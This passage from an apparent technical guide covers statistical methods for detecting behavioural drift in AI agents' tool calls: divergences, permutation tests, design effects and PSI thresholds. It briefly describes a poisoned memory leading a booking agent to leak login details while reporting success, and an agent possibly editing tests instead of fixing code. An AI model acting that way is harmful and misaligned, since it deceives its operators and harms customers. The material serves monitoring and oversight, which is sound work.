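| KL divergence | 0.089 nats | None | Infinite | A fixed reference in which every tool has many calls |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.021 nats | 0.693 nats | Finite | Automatic monitoring, where tools come and go |
| PSI | 0.17 | None | Infinite without an added constant | Teams that already use PSI for other data |

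None of these values shows whether a shift has occurred, because that depends on how much the unchanged agent's mix varies by chance.

Measures such as total variation also treat all tools alike. If ten deletions replace ten reads in 1,000 calls, the total variation is only 0.01. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests assigning severities or costs to outcomes to build a measure of risk. A simpler precaution is to count the calls to dangerous tools separately and have a person look at every new one.

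### Order and volume

The sequences "read, edit, run" and "edit, run, read" have identical shares, but in the second the agent edits before it has read anything. Tool Sequence Similarity would register the difference. A table of which tool follows which also shows what kind of habit has changed. This is the row for edits in the example:

| Next step after an edit | Before (200 edits) | After (350 edits) |
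|---|---|---|
| Read | 20% | 10% |
| Search | 5% | 2% |
| Edit | 25% | 50% |
| Run | 40% | 28% |
| Session ends | 10% | 10% |

The agent now runs a command after a smaller share of its edits and more often makes another edit instead. Of the 50 sessions, 35 now end with an edit the agent never tested (10% of 350 edits), compared with 20 before, even though the percentage in the last row looks stable.

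A complete table for 40 tools would have 1,600 cells, most of them empty, so grouping the tools into broad categories works better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) slides a fixed-length window along each trace and lists the most frequent short sequences. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises order with three rates: how often the agent reads right after a write, how often it reads right before one, and how often it retries the same tool after an error. In the example, the rate of reading right after a write fell from 20% to 10%.

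Shares also hide volume. If the agent made half as many calls of every kind, all four measures would be zero. This is a realistic concern, since Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more. Calls per session fill the gap:

| | Read | Search | Edit | Run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per session before | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Calls per session after | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

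These figures show that the agent reads less, which the shares alone could not have shown. If the agent had still made 500 reads and 200 searches but had made 500 edits and 200 runs, reading would have fallen from 50% of calls to 36% even though the agent read just as much.

### Comparing arguments

For arguments, the operator makes a separate comparison for each tool. The right method depends on the type of value. These are invented figures for the same agent:

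| Argument | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: type of file | 15% test files | 40% test files | Total variation, 0.25 |
| Run: time limit | Median 120 seconds | Median 30 seconds | Difference in medians |
| Search: query | 10% close to an earlier query | 20% close to an earlier query | Embedding similarity |

The first row could mean that the agent has started changing the tests instead of fixing the code. Grouping the files by type matters because most paths appear only a few times. Rath's index uses KL divergence to compare argument values, and for raw paths the divergence would almost always be infinite.

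A stricter method is to start both versions from the same point. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's state just before an action and lets it continue twice, once with its memories intact and once after a language model has removed the suspect content from one of them. Both runs use the same model, tool state and random seed. A program then checks separately for differences in the tool, the arguments and the order of execution. *DriftGuard* repeats each pair of runs and takes a majority vote.

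In one airline-booking example, a memory that looked routine led the agent to a payment address controlled by an attacker. The agent reported a successful booking but had leaked the customer's login details. The number of tool calls might well have been the same as for any other booking.

### Personality traits in memory

MEMDRIFT, the benchmark Dabas and colleagues used in their memory experiments, isolates changes of this kind. It has 105 invented scenarios from seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario gives the model one tool, a professional task, and irrelevant memories of the user's private life that suggest a trait such as impatience, thrift or willingness to take risks.

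Each model made the tool call five times under each of three conditions: with no memories, with neutral memories and with trait memories. A rule-based program then counted the critical arguments that had changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. If $r_b$ is the share of critical arguments that got worse with trait memories and $r_n$ the share with neutral ones, the effect is

$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

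Suppose a tool has four critical arguments, and on average two get worse with trait memories and 0.2 get worse with neutral ones. Then Δ = 2/4 − 0.2/4 = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Subtracting the neutral result removes the effect of having any memories in the prompt. Across the eight models in the current version, Δ ranged from 0.33 to 0.78.

An earlier version of the work by Dabas and colleagues covered seven models and relied on a judge's scores, which rose by up to 3.6 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Counting changed arguments by rule gives stronger evidence because it needs no judge.

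An automated process revised each of these worst-case scenarios over four attempts to produce the largest possible shift in GPT-5.2. The memories could also share words with the tool's options. For instance, a memory about flying economy might prompt the model to pick an `economy` setting in an unrelated tool. To check for this, the researchers swapped in memories of the same trait from other scenarios that shared no words with the options. Δ fell from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4, so shared words explained more than half of the effect in that model. They explained little of it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, where Δ fell from 0.742 to 0.632.

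Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of critical arguments that got worse from 0.50 to 0.33, which was still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories.

Dabas and colleagues also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 608 whose arguments seemed vulnerable. They tested 50 flagged tools and 50 others with memories written to cause a shift, which occurred with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. An operator who can't monitor every argument could start with settings that trade speed, cost or convenience against caution, since those are the kind the scan looked for. Because each scenario offered only one tool, the study doesn't show whether memories also change which tool an agent picks.

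### Calls a task requires and calls the agent chooses

An agent can't cancel a reservation without calling the cancellation tool, so that call reveals nothing about its habits. Looking up the reservation first, just to be sure, is a choice. Yang and colleagues separate the two by comparing the successful runs of several models on the same task. If $\mathcal{M}_t^*$ is the set of models that completed task $t$, the required tools are the ones that all of these models used:

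$$F_t^{\text{required}}=\bigcap_{M\in\mathcal{M}_t^*}\mathrm{Tools}(M,t)$$

A tool counts as optional if only some of the successful models used it. The agreement between two models is the share of optional tools that both used or both skipped, averaged over tasks.

One study compared 18 models from eight providers on 150 customer-service tasks to find out whether models trained on another model's outputs pick up its habits. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 first looked up the customer by email, while GPT-5 started with a search by name and postcode. All three completed the task.

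Including tool calls that the task requires can hide most of the difference between two models. On optional tools alone, Gemini 3 Pro's tool use matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 66.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1's matched it 87.5% of the time. Counting all tools raised Gemini's figure to 82.5% and left Opus's unchanged, so the gap between them shrank from 20.8 points to 5.0. Across three models from developers other than Anthropic, including Gemini, counting all tools raised the match rate by an average of 12.2 points.

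Yang and colleagues also tested their measures on a known change by fine-tuning an open Qwen model on 200 traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On their overall score, which combines optional tools, order and the reuse of earlier results, Qwen's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1 fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A general-purpose measure that compares the whole graph of calls rose by about 0.2 for both, so it did not show which model Qwen had learned from. Agreement on optional tools was a weak signal by itself. It rose by only 0.05 for Claude, although it fell by 0.17 for R1.

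The method is easy to adapt to compare an agent before and after a change. The operator runs both versions on the same tasks and treats a tool as required if it appears in every successful run. Suppose every successful run reads files, edits them and runs tests, and the agent also searches in 90% of runs before the change and 30% after it. Two runs from before the change have an 82% chance of matching on whether the agent searches, compared with 34% for one run from before and one from after. Averaging over all four tools raises these figures to 95.5% and 83.5%, which makes the change look much smaller.

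With few runs, an optional tool can look required. A tool that the agent uses in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of appearing in all of five runs. If the operator has runs from other models, including them makes the classification more reliable because they show more ways to complete the task.

### When the work changes instead of the agent

The four-tool example may not involve a change in the agent at all. Suppose it handles two types of task and always works in the same way on each:

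| Task type | Read | Search | Edit | Run | Share of calls before | Share of calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | 56% | 22% | 14% | 8% | 80% | 30% |
| New features | 26% | 12% | 44% | 18% | 20% | 70% |

Before the change, reading makes up 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 26% = 50% of calls. After it, reading makes up 0.3 × 56% + 0.7 × 26% = 35%. The other tools' shares also match the example exactly. A week with more feature requests could therefore account for every divergence calculated above.

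Task mixes do differ this much in practice. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that new features made up 43.0% of the code changes that agents proposed for review, compared with 29.4% for humans. Agents that wrote directly to a project leaned towards fixing bugs. The study attributes the difference mainly to how people deploy the agents, not to the agents themselves. Moving one agent from a code editor to a cloud service could therefore change its tool mix.

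The best remedy is to replay the same tasks with both versions of the agent, starting fresh each time. The tasks should resemble the agent's real work. *Trace2Eval* (2026) sampled 20,000 traces from live coding traffic in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code. Compared with these traces, the popular test set SWE-bench overrepresents debugging. An operator who replayed only SWE-bench tasks could miss a change in how the agent explains code or builds new features. *Trace2Eval* first selected 300 candidate tasks to match the mix in live traffic, then narrowed them to 129.

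If replaying is impossible, the operator can compare within task types and combine the results using the old mix as weights:

$$\tilde q_i=\sum_t w_t^{\text{before}}\,q_{i\mid t}$$

Here $w_t^{\text{before}}$ is the share of calls that went to task type $t$ before the change, and $q_{i\mid t}$ is tool $i$'s share of calls within that type after the change. For the table above, the formula gives 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the same shares as before the change, so the total variation is zero.

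The adjustment is only as reliable as the task types. The bugs users report may become harder to fix while their label stays the same, and a new type of task has no earlier data to compare with. Labelling is also difficult. In *SWE-chat*, 31.5% of user prompts ended up in a broad "other" category. Labels should be based on the user's request, not the agent's actions. Otherwise, if an agent starts editing instead of investigating, its tasks will be labelled differently and the comparison will hide the change in behaviour.

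The tools themselves can also change, so an unchanged agent may stop using a tool because it has become unreliable. Comparing each tool's error rate before and after helps to spot this. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of tools that could do the same job and, without telling them, changed which group was reliable during a session. In a control session, which began from the same starting point, the reliable group stayed the same. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices.

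### Repetition after compaction

Two studies from 2026 found that agents repeat work after compaction, which affects what they can remember. In both studies, a count of calls by tool would have recorded the repeats as ordinary calls.

*Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of compaction that shrinks a model's KV cache instead of writing a summary. The cache stores internal numbers for each token the model has read, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The method keeps only a fifth of the entries from each completed turn, chosen by how much attention they received. The researchers tested it on 400 difficult research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark.

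With one version of the method, the small model Qwen3.5-4B answered 45.25% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.00% without compaction, but its median run grew from 20 turns to 40. The share of near-duplicate searches, those whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to that of an earlier search in the same run, rose from 11.7% to 21.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent was searching again for information that compaction had weakened.

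Some of this rise may come from length alone, because a search late in a long run has more earlier searches to resemble. Comparing only the first 20 turns of each run would remove most of this effect. The explanation is still plausible, because the small Gemma model did not take more turns (its median run went from 13 to 12) and its accuracy fell from 33.0% to 21.5%.

The extra searching does not always improve the score. On WideSearch, a benchmark that asks for large tables of facts, the same method more than doubled the length of Qwen's runs, but its score fell from 44.55 to 24.29.

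Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, ran seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, with and without compaction. Their agents kept a short working memory in place of the full history and rewrote it after every step. The researchers sorted the models into three groups by how they behaved without compaction:

- "Investigators" (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) inspected the data and kept going.
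- "Premature answerers" (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) often answered without using any tool.
- "Early stoppers" (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash) often gave up and repeated themselves.

They also clustered individual runs into types by features such as the number of identical actions and the error rate. With compaction, the share of long, repetitive runs among the early stoppers rose from 11% to 23%, while the investigators' runs hardly changed type. Average accuracy changed by at most two points in any group, so tracking the success rate would have revealed little of this change.

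The paper gives the same figures, 11% and 23%, for the effect of splitting the work among several agents. This looks like a copying error, but it may be correct. Sourati and colleagues tested every combination of compaction, split work and a written guide to the data. Among the early stoppers, 21% of runs were long and repetitive without the guide and 13% with it. Each of the three pairs of figures averages 17%, as expected if all three divide up the same set of runs.

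The agents repeated calls for different reasons. Among the premature answerers, 81% of repeats checked a result that was still in memory. In one case, GPT-5.5 recorded the right answer by its ninth call and then took about 300 more actions to verify it. Only 14% of the early stoppers' repeats were such checks, and most of the rest fetched information that a rewrite had dropped from memory. An operator needs the contents of the memory as well as the list of calls to tell these two kinds of repeat apart.

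GPT-5.5 also looped more often on longer tasks. With compaction, it looped in 22% of runs on tasks with one to three steps and in 70% on tasks with eleven or more. A replay set of short tasks would therefore miss many of these loops. Typical coding agents compact far less often than these agents did, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### Does falling variety within a run mean drift?

Some monitors look for drift inside a single run, on the theory that an agent which settles on one or two tools has become stuck. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

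$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero if every call goes to one tool and highest if the calls are spread evenly across the tools. Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories* measured it in public traces from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. The analysis compared the first four calls of each run with the last four, using the 812 traces that had at least eight calls. Entropy fell by at least 0.3 nats in 39.8% of those 812 traces, which Aegis calls a collapse.

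Aegis reports that the results form two peaks, one near zero and one around 0.4, with almost nothing between them, and concludes that agents "either stay open or fall off a cliff". The size of the windows explains at least part of this pattern. Four calls can be divided among tools in only five ways:

| Calls per tool | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.69 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 1.04 |
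| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.39 |

The smallest possible falls are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.48, so no run could show a fall between 0.13 and 0.35. A gradual decline would be almost impossible to see with windows this short.

The larger difficulty is that customer-service work naturally narrows to fewer tools. In one of the runs that Aegis counts as a collapse, the agent works as a competent employee would. It identifies the customer, opens the customer's details and looks at an order twice. In its last four calls, it looks at orders three more times and makes an exchange. Coding sessions follow a similar course. In *SWE-chat*, they typically begin with reading and searching, then move on to edits and builds. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) found that agents used a tool for exploring code mostly near the start of a run.

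Aegis acknowledges that narrowing may be appropriate and that its data can't show whether narrowing causes failure. It also found that the fall in entropy grew with the length of the run, from about zero at 8 calls to 0.6 nats at 26 or more. This could be because long tasks need more repetitive work at the end or because agents get stuck in them more often, and the entropy figures fit both explanations.

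On shop tasks, 48.2% of the traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a collapse, compared with 28.1% of those from GPT-4o. But only runs with at least eight calls were counted, which left 421 traces for Claude and 178 for GPT-4o. The two sets may contain different tasks and runs of different lengths, and length alone affects the result.

A fall in entropy during a run is therefore not evidence of a behavioural shift. To test for one, the operator should compare the same stage of the same tasks, such as the last quarter of each run, before and after a state change. If the agent also ended its runs with four order lookups before the change, that pattern is not a shift.

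Even then, entropy is a poor substitute for the divergences, because it doesn't depend on which tools the agent uses. An agent that replaced every read with a deletion would have the same entropy. In the four-tool example, entropy rises from 1.22 to 1.30 nats as the agent reads less and edits more, so an alert for falling entropy would not trigger.

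## Setting the threshold for a before-and-after comparison

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the four-tool coding agent's tool calls before and after the prompt edit was 0.021 nats. Two batches of sessions from an unedited agent would also differ a little, so the operator needs to know how often they would differ by at least that much. The threshold is the value that the divergence between two such batches exceeds only as often as the operator can tolerate, for example in one comparison out of 20. The same reasoning applies to the energy distance between embedded answers.

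### Comparing the unchanged agent with itself

The most direct method is to run the whole comparison many times on an agent that has not changed:

1. Collect plenty of sessions from the unchanged agent, say 200, spread over several days.
2. Draw two groups from them at random, with no session in both. Make each group as large as its counterpart in the real comparison, here 50 sessions.
3. Compute the measure between the two groups.
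4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times and sort the results.
5. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.
6. Raise an alarm if the real before-and-after value is higher.

The group sizes in step 2 can greatly affect the false alarm rate. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a monitor for agents in financial firms that compares the average embedding of an agent's written reasoning in 500 approved runs with the average of its latest 100. In a simulation with artificial embeddings, a threshold set by splitting the 500 runs in half and comparing the halves gave a false alarm rate of about 90% instead of the intended 5%.

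The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the group sizes. This sum is 0.008 for two groups of 250 and 0.012, or 50% more, for groups of 500 and 100. Because the distance combines 128 numbers, it stays close to its expected value, so a 50% increase lifts nearly every reading over the threshold. Drawing groups of 500 and 100 instead fixed the problem. These were drawn with replacement because there were only 500 runs to draw from.

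The unchanged sessions should also contain the same mix of work as the real comparison. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a detector raised an alarm on 29 of 45 fault-free batches of data (64%). It was reacting to a real change in the workload, because its reference data came from one level of demand and 30 of the batches came from two others. The 64% therefore shouldn't be read as the detector's false-alarm rate for an unchanged workload.

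A threshold set on one agent may not suit another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. With Llama 3 70B, one rule raised an alarm in 11 of 18 conversations that drifted, but also in 6 of 12 that did not. With Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 16 of 18 and 3 of 12. An operator who accepts a change to an agent should therefore set the threshold again for the new version.

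### Permutation tests

Many operators don't have 200 spare sessions. A permutation test needs only the sessions in the comparison itself. If the edit changed nothing, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce a difference as large as the real one. For tool counts, the steps are:

1. Compute the divergence between the 50 sessions before the edit and the 50 after it.
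2. Pool all 100 sessions and label 50 of them "before" and 50 "after" at random. Every call stays in its session.
3. Add up the calls under each label and compute the divergence again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 9,999 times, and count the shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the real one.
5. Add 1 to this count and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value, an estimate of how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.
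6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at or below the tolerated false-alarm rate.

For embeddings, answers should trade labels only with answers to the same probe. Suppose the operator has ten answers per side to each of 20 probes, all from separate sessions:

1. Compute the energy distance for each probe and average the 20 results.
2. For each probe, pool its 20 answers and relabel ten of them "before" and ten "after" at random.
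3. Compute the 20 energy distances again and average them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 and find the p-value as above.

This takes little computing, because the distances between individual answers never change. If one session supplied several answers, they all have to move together.

If an operator saves one session just before compaction and again just after it, and puts each probe to ten copies of each saved version, a small p-value shows that this session's agent changed, but not that compaction usually changes the agent. Testing that requires several sessions, each counted as a single unit however many copies it supplies.

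Shuffling individual calls instead of whole sessions would make chance differences between batches look much smaller than they are. In an extreme case, an agent spends each session either only reading or only editing, with equal probability. Over 50 sessions of 20 calls, its share of reads has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Shuffling the 1,000 calls individually would give an estimate of 1.6 points, so many chance differences between batches would be mistaken for changes in behaviour.

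With very few sessions, a permutation test can't give a small p-value. Three sessions before and three after allow only 20 ways to assign the labels. A symmetric measure such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same value when you swap the two labels, so at least two of the 20 assignments tie for the largest value, and the p-value can't fall below 2/20.

| Sessions a side | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible p-value |
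|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

If both versions of the agent worked on the same tasks, the test should swap their labels only within each task. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on setting up software environments, the tasks belong to 14 families that share files, so the test swaps two models' labels for a whole family at once. That allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 assignments, few enough to try them all. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 assignments gave a difference as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.0015. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 did, for a p-value of 0.59. If labels are swapped by task or family, the test needs at least six tasks or families to get a p-value below 5%, since five allow only 32 assignments and a smallest p-value of 0.06.

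### A formula for tool counts

For tool counts there is also a formula, which is useful for planning. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive the distribution of the Jensen-Shannon divergence when nothing has changed. With $m$ independent calls before, $n$ after and $k$ tools, it is approximately

$$\mathrm{JSD}\sim\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)\chi^2_{k-1}$$

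Here $\chi^2_{k-1}$ is the chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of $k-1$ squared standard normal variables. With $n$ calls on each side, $4n$ times the divergence follows this distribution.

Four tools give three degrees of freedom, and a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time. With 1,000 calls on each side, the threshold is 7.81/4,000, or about 0.002 nats, and the agent's 0.021 is about ten times that. With 50 calls on each side, the threshold is 7.81/200, or about 0.039 nats, and 0.021 would be weak evidence of a change because an unchanged agent would reach it in about 23% of comparisons.

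When nothing has changed, the KL divergence is about four times the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the PSI about eight times, so their thresholds are larger by the same factors. The approximation requires at least five expected calls to every tool on each side. With 50 calls a side, the command-running tool just meets this requirement, because its 10% share gives five expected calls. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations a side, and permutation tests where counts are too sparse. In their simulations with 200 observations a side and no real change, a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced 4.3% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 6.1% for KL.

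### Calls that cluster within sessions

The formula assumes independent calls, but calls in the same session are similar because they serve the same task. *Semiparametric clustered overdispersed multinomial goodness-of-fit of log-linear models* (2016) describes the same problem in medical data on sibling pairs, where the ordinary chi-squared test is invalid because siblings also resemble each other.

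The usual correction is to divide the number of calls by the design effect:

$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

In this formula, $m$ is the number of calls per session and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between sessions. The correlation is 0 if calls in the same session are no more alike than calls in different sessions, and 1 if every session uses a single tool. With 20 calls per session and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 calls are then equivalent to 149 independent calls, and the threshold rises from 0.002 to 0.013 nats.

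The observed 0.021 still counts as a shift, with a p-value of about 0.005, but by a much smaller margin. If the correlation were above 0.52, the threshold would exceed 0.021, so the operator has to estimate the correlation from the logs instead of guessing it.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

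The same study warns against pooling both sides of a comparison to estimate the correlation when each cluster belongs entirely to one side, as each session does here. A real shift makes sessions from the same period resemble each other, so pooling the periods inflates the correlation and raises the threshold, making the shift harder to detect. In one comparison, the design effect was 5.35 when estimated from the pooled data and 3.83 when estimated within each side.

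The design effect also depends on the quantity being estimated. In a document experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating a median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Likewise, an agent's deletions may cluster more than its reads. A permutation test on whole sessions does not require an estimate of the correlation, so it is the better choice for the final decision when there are enough sessions.

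### Where the limits of 0.1 and 0.25 come from

Many monitoring tools instead apply fixed limits to the PSI, usually 0.1 for a warning and 0.25 for action. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both numbers to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the lender has to rebuild its model. Lewis did not derive the limits from a statistical test or relate them to the amount of data.

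The chi-squared formula gives the chance that an unchanged agent with four tools exceeds these limits:

| Calls a side | 5% threshold for PSI | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, independent | 0.31 | 48% | 10% |
| 1,000, in sessions of 20 with correlation 0.3 | 0.10 | 6% | Below 0.1% |
| 1,000, independent | 0.016 | Practically none | Practically none |

With 50 calls a side, an unchanged agent would exceed the warning limit of 0.1 nearly half the time. In the middle row, the limit happens to match the 5% threshold almost exactly. With 1,000 independent calls, a PSI of 0.05 would not trigger a warning, even though it is three times the 5% threshold. Having more tools also raises the false-alarm rate. With ten tools and 50 calls a side, an unchanged agent would exceed 0.1 about 98% of the time.

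Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested a PSI limit of 0.2 on a public income data set by drawing a batch of unchanged data each day for 30 days. Batches of 50 records set off false alarms on all 30 days, batches of 100 on 29 days, and batches of 200 on 1.6 days on average. The data had 14 features, which probably gave each day more chances of a false alarm than a single tool mix would.

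With a fixed limit, the chance of flagging a real shift also depends on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated data with ten categories and a true PSI of 0.1, which is below the limit of 0.25. The measured PSI exceeded the limit in 55% of samples of 50, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. Whether the lender rebuilt its model would therefore have depended mostly on how much data it had.

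Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, put a 95% confidence band around the PSI and recommend acting only when the band stays above zero. In their loan data, the index jumped in April 2020, but lockdowns had cut applications to as few as 82 in one week, so the band was very wide. A smaller rise began in May and lasted, and its band stayed above zero.

For the coding agent, their formula combined with the design effect gives a PSI of 0.17, with a band from about 0.08 to 0.27. The band includes both traditional limits, so we can't tell from the data whether Lewis's rule calls for no action, an investigation or a rebuild.

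However, the band is a poor test of whether anything has changed. The PSI can't be negative, so chance alone always pushes it upwards. When nothing has changed, the PSI divided by its standard error is roughly the square root of a chi-squared variable. With four tools, this ratio exceeds 1.96 in about 28% of such comparisons, which puts the whole band above zero. Burakov and Sudjianto themselves call a closely related check a screening heuristic. The band is more useful for describing the size of a shift that another test has established.

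### The smallest shift a comparison can detect

A threshold with the right false-alarm rate may still miss almost every real change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* used 2,000 shuffled sequences in one part to set thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms. The best detector caught 6.7% of the real shifts, barely more than the 5% that random alarms would catch. Before relying on a comparison, an operator should work out the minimum detectable shift, the smallest true change that the comparison would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

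According to Kaplan, a true difference between two averages or two shares must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be detected 80% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level flags a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of measurements to pass that point, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Kaplan also reports that the true difference must be 1.16 times as large to be detected 90% of the time, and 1.29 times as large to be detected 95% of the time.

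In the coding example, reading makes up half of all calls, and each side has the equivalent of 149 independent calls. The standard error of the difference in the reading share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{149}}\approx 0.058$$

or 5.8 percentage points. The minimum detectable shift is 2.8 times that, about 16 points. The observed fall of 15 points was therefore about the smallest change that this comparison could detect reliably. In terms of the whole tool mix, the smallest true divergence that it would detect 80% of the time is about 0.018 nats.

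Longer sessions would barely help. With a within-session correlation of 0.3, 50 sessions give no more information than 50/0.3 ≈ 167 independent calls, however many calls each session contains. Running more sessions helps, but halving the minimum detectable shift takes four times as many.

With few tasks or probes, 2.8 is too optimistic, because the standard error is itself uncertain. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses a formula for $n$ paired differences with standard deviation $s$:

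$$\mathrm{MDE}=\left(t_{0.975,\,n-1}+t_{0.80,\,n-1}\right)\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MDE is the minimum detectable effect, and the $t$ values are percentiles of Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. The $t$ values add up to 3.1 for ten probes and 3.5 for six. If an operator scores answers to ten probes from 1 to 7 before and after a change, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, the MDE is 0.60 points, compared with 0.53 using the factor of 2.8.

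How the operator combines the evidence also affects how much data a comparison needs. In *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) calculate how many independent observations are enough to decide which of two known distributions produced them. For the two tool mixes in the example, about 140 calls are enough for an error rate of 5% if the operator weighs the full evidence from every call. If the operator instead labels each call "before" or "after" and goes with the majority, their guarantee requires about 6,300 calls. A real comparison needs more data in either case, because the operator has to estimate both mixes. But the gap between the two figures is a good reason not to have a judge label each answer "normal" or "changed" and then count the labels.

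### Important shifts and claims of no change

With enough data, almost any difference exceeds the threshold. With 100,000 independent calls on each side of the comparison, the threshold for four tools is 0.00002 nats. Moving one percentage point of calls from editing to reading gives about 0.00009 nats, which would trigger an alarm even though hardly anyone would care about so small a change. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note that large samples cast doubt on p-values for this reason, while rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

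Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether a shift exceeds a stated tolerance. The user chooses the largest acceptable change in any category's share, δ, and a larger change that would be serious, such as 2δ. Two thresholds then determine whether to carry on, watch more closely or act. Each threshold has its own error rate. In their banking examples, a shift of δ leads to action at most 5% of the time, and a shift at the serious level is judged acceptable 10% of the time.

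This is a sensible design, but their recommended δ undermines it. They tie δ to the standard error, so it shrinks as data accumulate, and what counts as an important difference again depends on the sample size. In their examples, δ is 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in five categories and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories. A better approach is to choose the tolerance from its consequences, for instance 10 points for reading and none for deleting, and to accept that a small sample may not settle the question.

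A non-significant result needs the same care. Suppose that after another edit, the share of reads falls from 50% to 48%, with the same standard error of 5.8 points. The difference is far from significant, but the true fall could be much larger. For such results, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. Here the interval runs from −11.5 to +7.5 points, so the bound is ±11.5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because showing that the change is within the bound takes two tests, one to rule out a larger fall and one to rule out a larger rise, each at the 5% level.

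An operator who wants to claim that reading changed by less than 5 points should set that limit before looking at the data. In this example, supporting that claim would take more than 180 sessions on each side of the comparison, even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

Rare actions need a different bound. If an agent makes no unapproved deletions in 50 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% of sessions at the 95% confidence level, because an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of making none in 50 sessions. At that rate, an agent that handles a hundred inboxes a day might make several unapproved deletions daily.

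### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

The 5% level is only a convention. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) recommends choosing the level based on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate in the long run. The harm from missing a real shift matters just as much.

Suppose one edit in ten causes a real shift, equal in size to the minimum detectable shift at the usual settings. The table gives the expected hours of work lost per edit for two invented agents. For agent A, which pays refunds, a missed shift wastes 100 hours and a false alarm wastes 2. For agent B, which drafts internal notes, a missed shift wastes 5 hours and a false alarm wastes 10, because the team always responds to an alarm by undoing the edit.

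| False-alarm rate | Shifts missed | Cost for agent A | Cost for agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 20% | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 6% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

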